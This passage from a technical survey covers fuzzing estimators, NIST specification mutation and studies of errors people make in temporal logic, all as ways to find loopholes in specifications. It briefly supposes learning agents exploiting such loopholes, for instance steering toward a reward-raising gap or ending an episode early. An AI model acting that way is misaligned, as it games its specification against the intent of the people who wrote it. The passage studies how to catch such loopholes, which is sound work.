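Suppose that one search of φ finds 6 loopholes and a second finds 5, including 4 of the first 6. The second search's detection rate is then about two thirds. If its 5 loopholes are two thirds of the total, the total is 5 × 6/4 = 7.5. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. Mills's formula is a version of it in which the planted errors replace the loopholes found by the first search.

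The two searches have found 7 different loopholes between them, so an estimate of 7.5 suggests that they have found nearly everything, but the counts are too small for the estimate to be precise. Even if the searches are independent and every loophole is equally easy to find, the same kind of calculation as before gives a range from 7 to 17 loopholes in total.

Blind spots that the searches share are a bigger problem. Suppose φ has 16 loopholes, and 8 of them are in situations that neither search ever produces. The first search finds 6 of the other 8, the second finds 5, and they have 4 in common. The estimate is still 7.5, and it would be the same even if neither search could reach 100 loopholes, because those loopholes don't affect any of the three counts.

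The estimate can be too low even when each search could find every loophole. If some loopholes are easy for both searches and others are hard for both, the searches will mostly find the easy ones, and their lists will overlap more than independent lists would. The estimate divides by the overlap, so more overlap lowers it. If the searches are good at different things, their lists overlap less and the estimate is too high. With only one loophole in common, lists of the same sizes, 6 and 5, would give an estimate of 30.

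In software inspection, several people read the same design and list the errors they find, and these lists replace the two catches. Inspectors are not independent either, because they may overlook the same errors. In numerical tests, an estimator that accounted for the correlations between inspectors did better than the traditional ones that assume independence.

Two searches of a specification can easily share blind spots by accident. Two learning agents trained on the same reward with different random seeds will both avoid a loophole that lowers their reward. Even two quite different searches can share a blind spot if the same reviewers judge their traces, since a loophole the reviewers don't recognise will be missing from both lists. It would be better to pair, say, a learner with a fuzzer and have different people judge the results, though this still wouldn't guarantee independence.

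### How often new behaviour still appears

*Estimating the Number of Faults* (Lloyd, Yip and Chan, 1999) compares three ways to run such an experiment. The tester can remove each fault once it is found, mark it and leave it in place, or plant a known number of faults. Leaving faults in place lets the tester count how often each one recurs, and those counts help estimate how many faults haven't appeared.

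*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this idea to fuzzing. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest sees some species many times and others only once. Many one-off sightings suggest that more species remain to be found. For a fuzzer, the individuals are test inputs, and a species is any kind of behaviour the tester can tell apart, such as a path through the program. Böhme hypothesises that the rare species already seen contain almost all the available information about the unseen ones.

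The simplest estimate is Good-Turing, which puts the chance that the next input will show a new species at f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in n inputs. This works because an input removed at random from the n can stand in for the next one. Its species is absent from the rest only if it was seen exactly once, which has probability f₁/n.

In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer called AFL tested a program that decodes JPEG images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was about 0.8 in a million. If every bug shows up as a new path, this chance is also an upper limit on the *residual risk*, the chance that the next input triggers a bug that testing hasn't yet found.

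A second formula, the Chao1 estimator, gives the total number of species:

S(n) + ((n − 1)/n) · f₁²/(2f₂),

where S(n) is the number seen so far and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, with 447 seen once and 70 seen twice. This gives about 6,370 paths in all, so the fuzzer had found 77.6% of them. After 24 hours it had about 150 more paths, and the estimate had fallen to about 5,200, which put it at 97.9%.

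Böhme let the fuzzer run for a week, and it found 5,392 paths. The estimate at 24 hours was therefore too low, and the fuzzer had found at most about 95% of the paths by then. The estimate at 12 hours looks too high, since the estimate at the end of the week was 5,408. These errors are modest, but they show that the formula's estimates can be too low or too high. In theory, the formula gives only a lower limit on the number of species, unless the rare species are all about equally rare.

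Böhme also ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each of six programs. The average error in the estimated total fell within 10% in the first 12 hours for four programs and after 48 hours for the other two. The error was measured against the total that the same formula gave at 100 hours, which may itself be too low. For one program, an XML parser, the fuzzer had found about 7,700 paths on average after 100 hours, an estimated 66% of the total, and about 10,800 after 800 hours.

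### How accurate are these estimates?

The formulas assume that the chance of each behaviour stays the same. This is true of a fuzzer that generates inputs blindly, but a *greybox* fuzzer like AFL keeps the inputs that reach new code and modifies them further. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, point out that the probability of discovering a particular error therefore rises during the campaign. Estimates based on early counts are therefore too low for later discoveries.

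Later tests have been less encouraging than Böhme's. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) examined week-long campaigns with 11 fuzzers on 32 programs. On a logarithmic time scale, code coverage visibly plateaued for only one program. All seven estimators of maximum coverage it tested became more accurate with longer campaigns, but where the true maximum was unknown, they all predicted maximums that the fuzzer later exceeded.

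Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that f₁/n can overestimate the probability of a discovery when the species are pieces of code. One input can reach many new pieces at once, so f₁/n gives the expected number of new pieces per input, which can exceed 1. In their hypothetical example, the 100th input enters a rarely visited part of a program, the number of pieces seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimated probability becomes 10.21. They instead count the inputs that contain at least one piece seen once, which gives 3 out of 100. For blind fuzzing of eight real programs, this cut the median error to about a fifth of its previous size.

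Their results for greybox fuzzing were much worse. One estimator designed for it uses only the inputs generated since the fuzzer last added to its collection. It put the risk at least 100 times too low on every program, and typically about 2,600 times too low. Their own estimator did better, but its estimates were still typically about 30 times too high. Someone using an estimate to decide when it is safe to stop would waste time if it were too high and have false confidence if it were too low.

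These estimates are hard to improve because nobody knows how much code is reachable in a large real program. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, plan to generate large artificial programs in which they know what code is reachable. This applies the idea of planting known errors to reachable code. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, plan to test a proposed rule for when to trust the estimates: wait until f₁, the number of species seen once, has fallen to equal f₂, the number seen twice. From then on, the number of unseen species should be no more than f₁. Böhme's JPEG campaign had not reached that point after 24 hours, with 95 paths seen once and 42 seen twice. It found about 300 more paths in the rest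 of the week.

### Species of robot behaviour

For the warehouse robot, a fuzzer could make 100,000 random runs, and a script could group them by their sequence of labels. If 12 sequences occurred exactly once, the chance that the next run would produce a new sequence would be about 12 in 100,000. This calculation doesn't require knowing the intent.

However, a loophole need not produce a new sequence. A robot that drops the parcel and breaks it may leave the same labels as one that sets it down gently, so the run would belong to a species the fuzzer had already recorded. The figure also applies only to random driving. A learner that earns more reward through a loophole will move towards it, however rarely a random run would find it. Greybox fuzzers have a weaker version of this problem.

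Species estimates may be more useful for counting mutants. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests treating each mutant as a species, so that the estimated total is the number of mutants that testing could ever detect. In the large-simulator version of the robot experiment, 34 mutants might have had a reachable loophole, and the search exposed 21. If 6 of these had each been exposed by exactly one run and 3 by exactly two, the estimated total would be 21 + 6²/(2 × 3) = 27, for a detection rate of 78%. This is close to the 75% the model checker gave, though the counts of 6 and 3 are invented.

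The calculation requires checking the same runs against every mutant. This is easy with a random fuzzer, whose runs don't depend on the specification, but a learner trains separately on each mutant and so produces different runs for each. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) concludes that the method can't be used with fuzzers that generate new inputs for each mutant, for the same reason.

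## Mutated specifications searched exhaustively by model checkers

On a finite model, a model checker can determine exactly which mutants are detectable, whereas a fuzzer's user has to estimate what remains unseen. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began to combine model checkers with mutation in the late 1990s. This work includes the cruise control and processor stack specifications mutated by Black and colleagues, which produced heavily overlapping mutants.

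### From a mutated formula to a test

The NIST group wanted to generate tests for programs, not find loopholes. In *Using Model Checking to Generate Tests from Specifications*, Ammann, Black and Majurski (1998) used a model checker to produce both the inputs and the correct outputs that a complete test needs.

Their formulas are in computation tree logic, a relative of LTL in which each time operator also specifies whether it applies to all runs or to at least one. AG p means that p holds at every step of every run, AF p means that every run eventually reaches a step where p holds, and AX p means that p holds at every possible next step.

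*Mutation of Model Checker Specifications for Test Generation and Evaluation*, by Black, Okun and Yesha, gives the example of a machine that is either ready or busy. If it is ready and a request arrives, it is busy at the next step. Otherwise, it may be in either state next. The paper's method restates each transition rule as a formula, here AG(ready ∧ request → AX busy), which the machine satisfies by construction.

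Deleting "request" from the formula leaves AG(ready → AX busy), which the machine does not satisfy. The model checker returns a counterexample in which the machine is ready, no request arrives, and the machine is still ready at the next step. This run becomes a test. A program whose author forgot the condition would fail it by going busy without a request.

The test is unfair for this machine, because a correct program may also go busy without a request. Ammann and colleagues therefore require a deterministic specification for tests of this kind.

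If the machine satisfies the mutated formula, the model checker finds no counterexample, and the experimenter discards the mutant. Ammann and colleagues present this automatic removal of equivalent mutants as a big advantage over mutating programs. But the filter also removes mutants that aren't equivalent in the sense used for the warehouse robot, because any edit that only loosens a formula leaves it true of the machine. For example, fixing x at "true" in AG(x ∨ y) gives a formula that nothing can violate, so it yields no test. These loosening edits are the most useful kind for a loophole search. The counterexamples the method does produce satisfy the original formula and violate the mutant, which is the reverse of what a loophole search needs.

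Ammann and colleagues also mutated the machine instead of the formulas, for example by deleting a condition from one of its transition rules. The counterexample is then a behavior that the faulty machine allows but the original formulas forbid, as with a loophole. They call this a failing test because a correct program should not behave that way. The later NIST work concentrated on mutated formulas.

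### The operators

Black and colleagues used eight basic operators. Most of the examples below start from AG(request → AF busy), which requires that every request eventually makes the machine busy.

| Operator | Mutant | What the mutant requires |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | AG AF busy | The machine keeps becoming busy, with or without requests |
| Simple expression negation | AG(¬request → AF busy) | The machine becomes busy after any step without a request |
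| Expression negation | AG ¬(request → AF busy) | There is always a request, and the machine can always avoid becoming busy |
| Logical operator replacement | AG(request ∧ AF busy) | There is always a request, and the machine keeps becoming busy |
| Operand replacement | AG(request → AF ready) | Every request is followed by a ready state |
| Stuck-at | AG(request → AF true) | Nothing |
| Relational operator replacement | AG(pressure ≤ 100), from AG(pressure < 100) | A pressure of exactly 100 is now acceptable |
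| Associative shift | AG(x ∧ (y → z)), from AG(x ∧ y → z) | x must hold at every step |

None of these operators swaps "always" for "eventually". Okun (2004) explains in *Specification Mutation for Test Generation and Analysis*, a doctoral thesis that extends the 2000 work, that such edits change the meaning so much that the mutants are trivial to detect. Omitting them is a sensible way to save effort when testing programs, but for the warehouse robot, changing G¬h to F¬h opened a loophole that a search could miss.

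The group justified small edits with a "competent specifier hypothesis", the assumption that people write specifications close to what they want. They modelled it on the competent programmer hypothesis. It doesn't identify which small errors people make, so a list of edits drawn from recorded misconceptions would have a firmer basis.

### Hard and easy mutants

Some mutants are much easier to detect than others. For example, the formula a ∧ b has eight possible tests if there is a third variable c that doesn't appear in it, one for each way to make the three variables true or false. A test detects a mutant if the mutant and the original have different truth values on that test.

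| Edit to a ∧ b | Tests that detect it | Number out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a with a ∧ c | a and b true, c false | 1 |
| Replace a with a ∨ c | a false, b and c true | 1 |
| Replace a with c | b true, a and c different | 2 |
| Replace a with ¬a | b true | 4 |
| Negate the whole formula | All | 8 |

A test that detects either of the two insertions also detects the replacement of a by c. Any test that detects the replacement also detects the negation of a, and any test that detects the negation of a also detects the negation of the whole expression. This hierarchy lets a tester skip an easy mutant after detecting the corresponding hard one.

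In Okun's proof, a test detects an edit to a formula when the edited part changes its truth value and that change alters the value of the whole formula. Whether the change affects the whole formula depends only on where the edit is. Negating a part always changes its value, so a test that detects any other edit at that place also detects the negation. A change in a small part can affect the whole formula only by changing the value of every larger part that contains it, so the same test also detects the negation of each larger part.

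Black and colleagues had relied on an earlier proof for formulas written as an "or" of "ands". Okun's proof covers any logical expression without time operators.

The guarantee is useless if no test can detect the hard mutant. Okun's example is a ∧ (a ↔ b), which is true only when a and b are both true. Replacing the first a with b gives an equivalent formula, so no test can detect that mutant, but a test with both variables true would detect the mutant that negates the first a. Okun notes that such formulas are rather unnatural. A tester can use the easier mutant whenever the harder one is equivalent to the original formula.

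The hierarchy has a more serious problem with loopholes, because it compares formulas at a single moment and a loophole is a whole run. In the warehouse specification, replacing h with c turns G¬h into G¬c, so the robot must never charge. The shortcut through the human zone satisfies this mutant and is a loophole. Negating the clause instead gives G h, which should be an easier mutant according to the hierarchy. However, G h requires the robot to be in the human zone from the first step, and the robot starts outside, so no run satisfies it and there is no loophole to find.

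The NIST tests avoid this problem for "always" formulas. One bad step is enough to violate such a formula, but a loophole must satisfy the mutant at every step. Someone grading a loophole search therefore can't assume that finding a loophole in a hard mutant implies finding one in an easier mutant.

### How easy mutants inflate a score

A weak search that tries one of the eight tests at random detects the five mutants of a ∧ b with probabilities 1/8, 1/8, 2/8, 4/8 and 8/8, an average of 40%. On the two insertions alone, its average is 12.5%. Any tests that detect both insertions also detect the other three mutants, so those three are redundant, but including them more than triples the score.

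The result is similar when counting only loopholes, meaning tests that the mutant accepts and a ∧ b rejects. The mutant with a ∧ c is excluded because it is stricter than the original. The other four have chances of 1/8, 1/8, 2/8 and 6/8, which average 31%.

Removing duplicates doesn't solve this, because no two of the five mutants mean the same thing. Black and colleagues saw the effect on a larger scale in a safety system that injects water into a nuclear reactor when the pressure is too low. Their mutation operators made 730 mutants. After removing duplicates and mutants that the system satisfied, they had 86 left, and 21 tests detected them all. It would therefore help to report the detection rate together with how many different behaviours the detected mutants represent and how the search did on the hardest mutants.

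### Which operators to use

To compare operators, Black and colleagues generated tests from one operator's mutants and measured what share of the distinct mutants from all the operators those tests detected. They call this share coverage.

Operand replacement combined with relational operator replacement reached 100% on all three systems, but it produced 202 to 405 mutants for each. Negating simple expressions reached 90.7% to 97.5% with only 72 to 83 mutants. Deleting conditions reached 87.2% to 97.5% with 72 to 109 mutants, and Black and colleagues suggest that it may be better than negation because programmers often forget conditions. Associative shifts did worst, at 47.7% on the reactor system.

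Okun repeated the comparison on four state machines, including a model of part of a secure operating system, and added an operator that changes a logical connective as subtly as possible. Replacing "or" with "exactly one of" is an example, since only a test with both parts true can detect it. With this operator added to each set, the recommendations were as follows:

- Operand, relational and off-by-one replacements had an average coverage of 99.5%, but they needed 4,478 mutants for the operating system.
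- Fixing conditions at true or false had an average coverage of 93.2%, with 1,003 mutants for the same model.
- Deleting whole expressions had an average coverage of 92.1%, with 921.

These figures depend on how the formulas are written. In 2000, negating simple expressions and fixing them at true or false had identical coverage on every system. In 2004, before the subtle operator was added, fixing them had 90.9% coverage and negating them had 81.0%. Okun attributes the difference to the form of the formulas. The earlier ones were written as "if this condition holds, the next state is such-and-such", and making the condition harder to meet only loosens such a formula. The later ones compared the mutated condition with the original at every step, so a difference in either direction counted.

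High coverage of specification mutants also did not lead to high fault detection in one of the programs, an aircraft collision-avoidance system written in C. Okun's largest operator set produced 81 tests that detected 99.8% of the distinct mutants of the system's specification. The same tests detected only 59% of 39 faulty versions of the program, which had faults planted by hand to be realistic. The program computes many intermediate values, and a test could make one of them wrong without affecting the output.

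Okun then gave the model checker two copies of the state machine, one with a planted error, and had it check whether their outputs could ever differ. The resulting 56 tests exposed all 39 faulty versions. The first set of tests fell short because of what the model checker had been told to look for, and a score measured on the specification's own mutants did not reveal this.

### A thousand errors and four commands

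Ernst, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *Autoformalizing Memory Device Specifications with Agents*, planted errors in descriptions of memory chips. Each chip is divided into banks, and a controller sends it commands, such as opening a row in a bank, reading from it and closing it. Published standards define in ordinary language which command sequences are legal, and the DDR5 standard is 496 pages long. Ernst and colleagues wrote reference Petri nets for 13 standards by hand and had language-model agents translate such standards into Petri nets.

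A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens sit in places, and a transition can fire only when the places leading into it hold enough tokens. Here the transitions are commands, and a token might mark a bank as having an open row. An inhibitor arc is a link that blocks a command while a certain place holds tokens.

Two nets can look different and still permit exactly the same command sequences, so it is more useful to compare the sequences. Checking them all is impractical. If 20 commands were available at each step, there would be 160,000 sequences of length 4 and about 4 × 10¹⁵ of length 12. A model checker avoids this growth by tracking states instead of sequences, but it must visit every state, and a modern chip has a great many because each of its banks can be in a different condition.

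Ernst and colleagues conjecture that, timing aside, two nets are equivalent for any number of banks if they permit the same command sequences of length 4 with one bank and with two. The conjecture applies under certain conditions, such as all banks behaving alike. They give no complete proof, but tested the claim by planting more than 1,000 errors in the reference nets. They removed inhibitor arcs, changed the number of tokens a command needs, altered which banks an arc applies to, and combined these edits. For each damaged net, they tried every sequence of up to four commands and always found one that only the damaged net or only the reference permits.

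The result measures whether a short bound is deep enough for edits of this kind. It doesn't measure how well a blind audit would do, because the search had access to the reference. If the errors were an independent random sample, the Wilson interval would put the detection rate above 99.6%. That assumption fails because the errors came from a few kinds of edit to at most 13 nets, but the result is still good evidence that a short bound suffices for those edits.

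One reason is that, under the conditions, only short command sequences are needed to expose an edit. For example, if an edit removes the rule against opening a second row in a bank that already has one open, two commands expose it. The conditions also require token counts to grow in proportion to the number of banks, so a rule that counts all 32 banks of a large chip counts only two in the small model.

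### Errors that need long traces

A small edit can take a very long run to expose. Suppose a rule allows the warehouse robot at most 1,000 deliveries between inspections, and someone changes the limit to 1,001. The shortest run that reveals the error contains 1,001 deliveries, so a search limited to shorter runs will always miss it.

The original warehouse example has the same problem on a smaller scale. Only the 8-move shortcut exposes two of its planted errors, and only the 12-move flat-battery run exposes the other three. A search of every run up to 4 moves finds none of them, a search up to 8 moves finds two, and a search up to 12 finds all five. If the experimenter had planted errors only in the human-zone rule, the 8-move search would have scored 100% but could not have found any loophole in the battery rule.

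A 100% detection rate shows that the search goes deep enough to find the planted errors. To test whether it also finds errors that appear only in longer traces, the experimenter has to plant such errors, record the length of the shortest trace that exposes each one, and report the detection rate by length. A model checker can usually find these lengths if the model is finite.

The choice of bound also affects how Ernst and colleagues grade their agents. They compare each agent's net with the reference on sequences of length 4 with two banks, and describe the best nets, for DDR2 to DDR4 and one other standard, as structurally perfect. If the conjecture is wrong for one of those nets, it could contain an error that only longer sequences expose and still receive a perfect score.

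The agents' own mistakes show some of what the planted errors left out. In one poor DDR5 net, the agent chose the wrong command for closing banks and omitted a whole family of read and write commands. Sequences of length 4 easily exposed these errors, since the agent's net and the reference agreed on only about 20% of the sequences that at least one of them permitted. But the agent had also written functions that didn't match the way the net labels its banks, so most of the timing rules never applied and the net accepted commands that came too soon after one another. Sequences without timing can't reveal this at any length, and none of the thousand planted errors concerned timing. Ernst and colleagues caught it with a separate score, which measures the share of the reference's timing rules that appear in the agent's net. This net scored about 15%.

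## Errors people make in temporal logic, and mutants built from them

One of the language-model agents that translated memory-chip standards made a timing mistake unlike any of the thousand planted errors. To avoid such gaps, an experimenter needs a record of the errors people make when they write specifications. Researchers based mainly at Brown University have built one for LTL by collecting wrong answers from students and experts over several years.

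### Four rounds of questions

*Little Tricky Logic*, by Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, reports four rounds of questions between 2020 and 2022. In round 1, 90 students on a logic course wrote LTL questions for one another, and software showed them a mix of new questions and ones that had already caused disagreement. Their wrong answers suggested 15 possible misconceptions, not all of which held up later.

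In round 2, 57 students from the following year's course answered 19 fixed questions about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. In round 3, 29 researchers with some experience of LTL, most of them in formal methods, each answered nine of these questions. In round 4, 11 students answered similar questions about a locomotive and explained their reasoning aloud. Their explanations helped distinguish misconceptions about the logic from slips.

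Subjects judged whether traces satisfy formulas, paraphrased formulas in English, and wrote formulas to express English sentences. Writing formulas was the hardest. Subjects got 47% wrong in round 2, 28% in round 3 and 47% in round 4, compared with 23%, 15% and 24% for paraphrasing. The English sentences were short. One required the red light to be on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. A correct answer is ¬red U (red ∧ X G¬red), which keeps red off until some step, turns it on there, and keeps it off from the next step on.

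The students could check the syntax of their formulas but had no help with the meaning, so error rates might be lower in real projects with better tools. But a tool that compares a formula with a system won't report an error if both are wrong in the same way.

### Which errors they made

Two of the researchers developed a code book, a list of 11 labels with rules for applying them. In a final test, they labelled 28 answers independently and reached a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, of 0.91 out of 1. The table gives an example of each label, the example's effect on what the formula accepts, and the number of cases in rounds 2, 3 and 4 when subjects wrote formulas.

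| Label | Expected | Written instead | Cases | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit G | G(x → G y) | G(x → y) | 47, 7, 10 | Looser |
| Other Implicit | F x ∧ G(x → X G¬x) | F(x ∧ X G¬x) | 30, 4, 8 | Looser |
| Bad State Quantification | x U y | (G x) U y | 22, 1, 2 | Stricter |
| Reasonable Variant | F blue | ¬blue ∧ F blue | 18, 1, 0 | Stricter |
| Bad State Index | x U (y ∧ F z) | (x U y) ∧ F z | 11, 3, 3 | Looser |
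| Bad Prop | G x | G y | 9, 2, 6 | Looser in some ways, stricter in others |
| Implicit F | F x | x | 10, 0, 3 | Stricter |
| Unlabeled | Any | An answer too tangled to classify | 3, 1, 1 | Unknown |
| Precedence | (x ∧ y) → z | x ∧ y → z, without brackets | 2, 0, 0 | Depends on the grouping |
| Weak U | x U y | F y ∧ (x U y) | 2, 0, 0 | None |
| Exclusive U | x U (¬x ∧ y) | x U y | 0, 0, 0 | Looser |

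The most common error was a missing G, which occurred in at least one answer to every question. For example, if blue must come on whenever red is on, either at once or later, the formula is G(red → F blue). Without the G, the formula applies only to the first step. The same error in the warehouse specification let the robot ignore its battery light.

Subjects rarely swapped one temporal operator for another. Answers labelled Bad State Quantification typically contained an extra operator, as in (G red) U ¬red. Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable, but a trace that starts with red off satisfies it, because ¬red already holds at the first step and so G red never has to. Replacing "always" with "eventually" is an obvious edit to automate, and two of the six planted errors in the warehouse example were made this way. But a set of mutants made mostly of such swaps would test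 a search on errors people seldom make.

Most of the common errors leave something out. The label Other Implicit applies only to answers that require too little. Implicit G covers both missing and unnecessary Gs, but people writing formulas mostly left out Gs that were needed. These two account for 106 of the 206 labels in the table, though one answer can have several labels. So about half of the labels mark errors that usually loosen a formula, which can open a loophole.

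### Finite traces and experts

Training episodes end, so errors about finite traces matter for reinforcement learning. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) reports five more surveys. On the finite-trace questions, two groups of students on a course about self-programming agents got 21% and 25% of the formulas wrong. Attendees of a research symposium on finite-trace logic got 34% wrong, but they answered a random selection of the questions, many of them in a 15-minute slot, so this doesn't show that experts do worse than students. Beginners on an embedded-systems course, who wrote ordinary LTL, got 66% wrong before a lecture on it and 63% wrong on a longer and harder set afterwards.

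The wrong answers led to six new labels:

- *Implicit Prefix* covers formulas that describe the end of a trace correctly but leave the beginning free. For "red is on exactly once", 14 people wrote F(red ∧ X G¬red), which lets red come on any number of times as long as there is a last time.
- *Spreading X* is the belief that X also constrains the steps before the one it refers to. To prevent red from staying on for three states in a row, beginners wrote G(¬X X X red), which keeps red off from the fourth state onwards but allows it in all of the first three.
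- *Length* covers formulas that require too many or too few states. For a light that is on, then off, and keeps alternating, some wrote a formula that a single lit state satisfies. An agent that can end its episode early could exploit that.
- *Trace-Split U* covers formulas that would make sense if the two sides of U applied to separate parts of the trace. For "blue is on in at least two states", the answer (F blue) U (F blue) needs only one.
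- *Cycle G* is the expectation that G applies to one state, skips a few and then applies again. Two people wrote G(blue ∧ X¬blue) for an alternating light, which no trace satisfies.
- *Last* covers attempts to describe a final state in ordinary LTL, where traces have no end.

Among the three groups that took the finite-trace survey, 20 of the errors in writing formulas were Implicit Prefix, 14 were Implicit G, and only 3 were Bad State Quantification. Among the beginners, Implicit G was still the most common, with 46 errors. Missing constraints were therefore common in every group, but the type of missing constraint varied with the writers' experience and the questions.

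### How the English sentence contributes

In *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, Gordon compared each wrong formula from rounds 3 and 4 of the original study with the English sentence it was meant to express, to see whether a known feature of English could explain the mistake. He found such a feature for 12 of the 15 expert mistakes and 12 of the 25 student mistakes.

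The most common explanation was that English often doesn't mark whether a sentence is about one occasion or every occasion. "The door will open when you approach" could describe a single visit or a general rule, and a writer who has a single visit in mind will leave out the G. Gordon used this explanation for 8 of the expert mistakes and 10 of the student ones.

Another cause is that "and" in a story often means "and then", whereas LTL evaluates both sides of ∧ at the same moment. For the sentence about red being on exactly once, one expert wrote ¬red U (red ∧ G¬red). Without an X before the G, the formula requires red to be both on and off at the same step, so no trace satisfies it.

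Gordon did all the labelling himself, and the data can't show whether an error was a misreading or a slip. But if he is right, the likely errors depend on the wording of the requirement as well as on the formula. An experimenter would then have good reason to plant a mutant that omits G when a requirement begins with "whenever".

### Misconceptions as rewrite rules

Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, built the LTL Tutor, a free website that makes mutants from these misconceptions. It generates a random formula, translates it mechanically into English, and asks the learner to pick the matching formula from several options. The wrong options are mutants of the right one, and each comes from a rewrite rule linked to a misconception, so a wrong choice suggests what the learner has misunderstood. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues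 (2023) had already made "conceptual" mutants of this kind for student programs, but that earlier method was only partly automated and needed a lot of expert work.

The tutor's developers rejected purely syntactic mutants. The rule that the headlight must come on, now or later, whenever the engine is on is correctly written as G(e → F h). Syntactic edits might give G(e ∧ F h), (G e) → F h or G(F h → e). Prasad and colleagues argue that a learner is very unlikely to choose G(e ∧ F h), since the rule contains no "and". Even if a learner did choose it, a teacher couldn't tell why. The tutor instead offers formulas such as e → F h (Implicit G), G(e → h) (Implicit F) and F(e → h) (Bad State Quantification).

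This argument is too strong, at least for beginners. One of the code book's examples of Bad Prop is an answer that says x and y both hold when the right answer is "if x then y". Bad Prop had 17 cases in rounds 2 to 4, and 30 among the formulas written by the beginners on the embedded-systems course. The label also covers using the wrong variable, and the published counts don't separate the two. The tutor has no rule for Bad Prop, so it never offers learners this kind of error. Its developers plan to try some of the rejected mutants later to see whether learners choose them.

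Whether a mutant opens a loophole depends on what it accepts, regardless of the error that produced it. G(e ∧ F h) is stricter than the original, so it can't open one. The other two syntactic mutants can. (G e) → F h requires the headlight only if the engine never stops, and G(F h → e) reverses the implication, as in the warehouse example.

The two families of mutants overlap. The tutor has a rule that deletes one side of an "and", much like the NIST group's missing-condition operator. But none of the NIST group's eight operators removes a temporal operator, so they never produce the most common human error.

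### Which rules open loopholes

The tutor's paper gives its rules as rewrites, where α, β and δ stand for any formulas and ⋈ for any binary operator. The table sorts the rules by their effect on a whole formula over infinite traces. A loosening rule can only add accepted traces, a tightening rule can only remove them, and a mixed rule can do both.

| Misconception | Loosening rules | Tightening rules | Other rules |
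|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit G | Gα ⇝ α | | |
| Implicit F | | Fα ⇝ α | |
| Bad State Quantification | Gα ⇝ Fα; αUβ ⇝ (Fα)Uβ; αUβ ⇝ αU(Fβ) | Fα ⇝ Gα; αUβ ⇝ (Gα)Uβ; αUβ ⇝ αU(Gβ) | αUβ ⇝ βUα (mixed) |
| Precedence | | | α⋈(β⋈δ) ⇝ (α⋈β)⋈δ (depends on ⋈) |
| Exclusive U | αU(¬α∧β) ⇝ αUβ | | |
| Weak U | | | αUβ ⇝ (αUβ)∧Fβ (no change) |
| Bad State Index | δU(α∧Fβ) ⇝ (δUα)∧Fβ | δU(α∧Gβ) ⇝ (δUα)∧Gβ; δU(α∨Gβ) ⇝ (δUα)∨Gβ; δU(α→Fβ) ⇝ (δUα)→Fβ; δU(α→Gβ) ⇝ (δUα)→Gβ | X(α∧β) ⇝ (Xα)∧β (mixed); XX…Xα ⇝ Xα (mixed) |
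| Other Implicit | αU(Gα) ⇝ α∧F(Gα); Xα ⇝ Fα | Fα∧G(β→X(Gβ)) ⇝ α∧X(Gβ) | (¬α)Uα ⇝ Fα (no change); α⋈β ⇝ α and α⋈β ⇝ β (depend on ⋈); ¬α ⇝ α (mixed) |

Of these 26 rules, 8 loosen the formula, 9 tighten it and 4 are mixed. The effect of three depends on the operator. For example, deleting one side of an "and" loosens the formula, but deleting one side of an "or" tightens it.

The remaining two rules don't change a formula's meaning. The Weak U rule adds Fβ to αUβ, which already requires β to happen. The rule appears to come from the original study, where some people wrote the unnecessary Fβ. Greenman and colleagues treated it as a sign that the writer thought U doesn't guarantee its right side. It may be useful evidence about the writer, but a quiz that offered the new formula as a wrong option would have two correct answers.

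The belief behind Weak U wouldn't open a loophole in a specification either. Suppose an author wants the robot to wait at the dock until a signal arrives, or forever if none does, and writes wait U signal in the belief that U allows this. The formula is too strict, because U requires the signal to arrive. A loophole requires the opposite mistake, where the author wants to guarantee the signal but uses an operator that doesn't.

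The rule that turns (¬α)Uα into Fα also makes no difference, because if α ever happens, it is false at every step before the first time it does. The real error behind this rule has a longer formula on the right side of U, as in the sentence about red being on exactly once, where replacing ¬red U (red ∧ X G¬red) with F(red ∧ X G¬red) does loosen the formula. The tutor can still produce this common error with the rule αUβ ⇝ αU(Fβ), since αU(Fβ) means the same as Fβ. The printed table also repeats the rule for δU(α∧Fβ). The neighbouring rows suggest that the duplicate should have had "or" in place of "and", but that would not change the meaning either.

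An experimenter can remove rewrites that have no effect by checking for equivalence, but must take more care in deciding whether the other rules tighten or loosen a formula. A rule that normally tightens a formula loosens it when applied inside a negation, and vice versa. For example, the warehouse clause G¬h, which keeps the robot out of the human zone, is equivalent to ¬F h. The Implicit F rule, normally a tightening rule, turns this into ¬h, which only requires the robot to be outside the zone at the first step. The robot always starts outside, so the mutated clause allows the shortcut.

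The left side of an implication has the same effect, because x → y means ¬x ∨ y. For example, F h → s requires a robot that will ever enter the human zone to sound its horn at the start. Removing the F gives h → s, which applies only if the robot starts inside the zone. The rule keeps its direction if the edited part is inside an even number of negations and left sides of implications, and reverses if the number is odd. An edit inside an "if and only if" can strengthen or weaken the formula.

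Five of the six errors planted in the warehouse specification are applications of the tutor's rules. The sixth, the converse of the battery rule, is one of the syntactic edits that Prasad and colleagues considered unlikely.

### What the tutor's users chose

By April 2025, about 254 people had used the tutor and answered 2,261 questions, 530 (23.4%) of them incorrectly. Implicit G accounted for 28.7% of the wrong answers, Other Implicit for 23.6% and Bad State Quantification for 19.2%. The three labels had the same order of frequency in the original study, where people wrote their own formulas.

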